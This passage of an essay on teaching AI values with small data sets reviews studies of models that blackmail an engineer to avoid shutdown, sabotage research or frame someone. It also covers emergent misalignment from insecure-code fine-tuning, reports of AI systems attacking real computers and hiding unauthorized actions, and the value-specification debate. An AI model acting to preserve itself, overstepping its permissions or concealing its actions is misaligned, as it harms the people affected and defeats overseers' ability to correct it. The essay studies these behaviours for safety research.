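The closest experiments come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an earlier study, its researchers put models into fictional scenarios that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of data for training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid such behavior. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

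| Training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Declining the temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is the most direct attempt at teaching by demonstration. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving correctly in situations much like the test barely helped. A dataset of the same size whose responses explained why the conduct was right worked far better. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These conversations were the least like the test, but training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with one twenty-eighth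 as much data.

The advice data also carried over better to different situations. On a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misconduct, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on scenarios like the test's can suppress the measured failure without much reducing misconduct in general. It can even be harmful, because it removes the warning sign. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

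The number of examples explains little of this. The researchers produced the advice data in several steps, and in the last one a model rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the answers determined whether the same kind of conversation, on the same topics, barely reduced misconduct or nearly eliminated it.

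Three million tokens is about two million words, which is tiny next to pretraining but far more than a handful of demonstrations. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the responses, starting from sections of the constitution. People contributed only the constitution, the instructions for the pipeline and the judgement of what worked. This supports the view that a pretrained model can expand a short statement of values into a large training set.

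Pretraining also seems to have been part of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training left gaps, the model fell back on what its pretraining text made likely. It treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and in science fiction, an AI that faces shutdown often turns on its makers. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Expectations from pretraining can reduce the number of examples needed when the text describes the right values, but here they increased it, as the robot's expectation of a 60-step limit did.

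To change this expectation, they trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the tests. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in a separate experiment the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning (training by reward). Documents taught the content of the constitution better than conversations did. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn a description of a character without fully adopting the character.

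Other work finds that modest training can change a model's behavior when the failure is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each failure already had a public benchmark, so the agents could reliably measure how well each attempt worked.

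*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which came from the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, gives a less favourable assessment. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tried many data sets and reported that several did not carry over. They used the blackmail tests to choose between data sets, so a good score on those tests is partly a result of the selection. The broader audit is better evidence, since they did not design the data around it.

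### Small lessons with large side effects

Fine-tuning on a small data set can also change a model far more than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time.

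The effect disappeared when the researchers had the user ask for insecure code for a security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. The model had apparently generalised from the kind of character who would secretly harm a user. A follow-up by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo the change.

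These results support the idea that fine-tuning selects something the model can already represent, since 6,000 code samples could not have taught a model what a malicious character says about politics or marriage. The results also show that the teacher doesn't control how broad the selection is, and that the number of examples alone doesn't determine it. Training on 10,000 transcripts of good conduct barely changed Claude's behaviour in very similar scenarios, while training on 6,000 samples of bad code changed GPT-4o's behaviour on subjects the code never touched.

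A teacher who works in a grid can compute such surprises in advance and avoid them. A pretrained model has learned on its own the features that matter, such as whether the assistant in the text is betraying someone, and the teacher may notice them only after the lesson.

### Does knowing human values mean acting on them?

Even a model that can describe human values perfectly might not pursue them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) reopened a long dispute about this. It responds to researchers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. In a parable by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it, because the wish left out most of what the person cared about.

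Barnett separates two problems. The first is to write down an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to build an AI that cares about maximising that function. In Barnett's reading, MIRI's researchers used to consider both problems hard. But GPT-4 answers moral questions sensibly and does what users mean, so a designer can ask such a model whether an outcome is good. Barnett concludes that the first problem is easier than MIRI had portrayed it. Barnett explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

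In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is shaping what an AI prefers, and that predicting what people approve of was never the hard part. He said the complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, which is more difficult and more dangerous than getting a single bit into them.

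The exchange then turned to the length of the message. In a summary that Barnett accepted, one commenter said that a very short program now points to roughly human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that the comparison is unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks the context and thinks too slowly to check every decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

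As the phone call shows, a short program proves that the information exists somewhere it can reach, but not that the system will act on the answer. Task complexity has the same limit when applied to values, because a program can score highly on ethics questions without affecting how an agent that calls it behaves.

A better model of the world shortens the message needed to specify any goal, including the wrong one, so what matters is which goal takes the shorter message. Suppose a learner favours short descriptions, and "what the owner values" takes 100 bits to specify while "what the owner would approve of on seeing it" takes 90. The learner then favours the second by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. If a better model shortens both descriptions by 40 bits, that ratio stays the same, even though the right goal now takes only 60 bits to specify.

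Examples can overcome this preference only if they are more likely under the first goal than under the second. Ten walks that are each twice as likely under the first goal bring the odds to about even, but a million walks that are equally likely under both goals leave the odds at 1,000 to 1.

Not everyone accepts the distinction between predicting and preferring. One participant asked how anyone could know that a language model only predicts human preferences, and argued that success in steering its behaviour is evidence about its motives. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, granted that current models care about our preferences but questioned whether powerful ones will do so robustly, meaning that they have no competing aims, generalise correctly and hold up under much stronger optimisation.

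Experiments since then partly support each side. In a transcript printed by Kutasov and colleagues, a model about to blackmail an engineer writes that the act "could be considered blackmail" and goes ahead because shutdown would end its ability to pursue its goal. Its output had already identified the moral problem, so better knowledge of ethics would not have helped, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction. But 3 million tokens of advice reduced such behaviour to about 1% in tests, so narrowing the gap between knowing and acting did not take very much data in this case.

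A year after the essay, Barnett restated its point more carefully, saying that language models usually do what users intend and don't pursue a badly worded goal to its literal extreme. That still describes most everyday use fairly well, but it is a weaker guide to agents that work alone for long periods. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These models are much more capable than GPT-4, and their failures are unlikely to come from not knowing what people would want.

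### Which candidate did the data select?

When a small data set improves a model's behaviour, there are usually several possible explanations. A model trained on 10,000 transcripts to decline blackmail may have learned to avoid harming people, to be careful in scenes that resemble those transcripts, or to behave well when it might be under test. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in training, just as limits of 5 and 1,000 did in the first garden. Claude Sonnet 4.5's record fits the second explanation better than the first, and the researchers learned this only from tests unlike its training.

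In Brown and Niekum's grids, the teacher can check whether the examples have ruled out every unwanted reward. No one has a list of the candidates inside a language model, so we can't say that a given data set is a teaching set for it. A low example count for a language model shows only that it passed the available tests after that much data.

More testing reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test scenarios, a tester can be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior in such scenarios is below about 0.3%. That could still mean up to about 3,000 incidents in a million uses. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate on their scenarios does not guarantee safety in others.

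Another approach is to look for the explanation inside the model. Lindsey describes this as a growing part of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which investigates why models misbehave and tries to catch misconduct that never appears in their written reasoning. The need is increasing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Transcripts in which the model states its reason, like the one about blackmail, may become harder to obtain.
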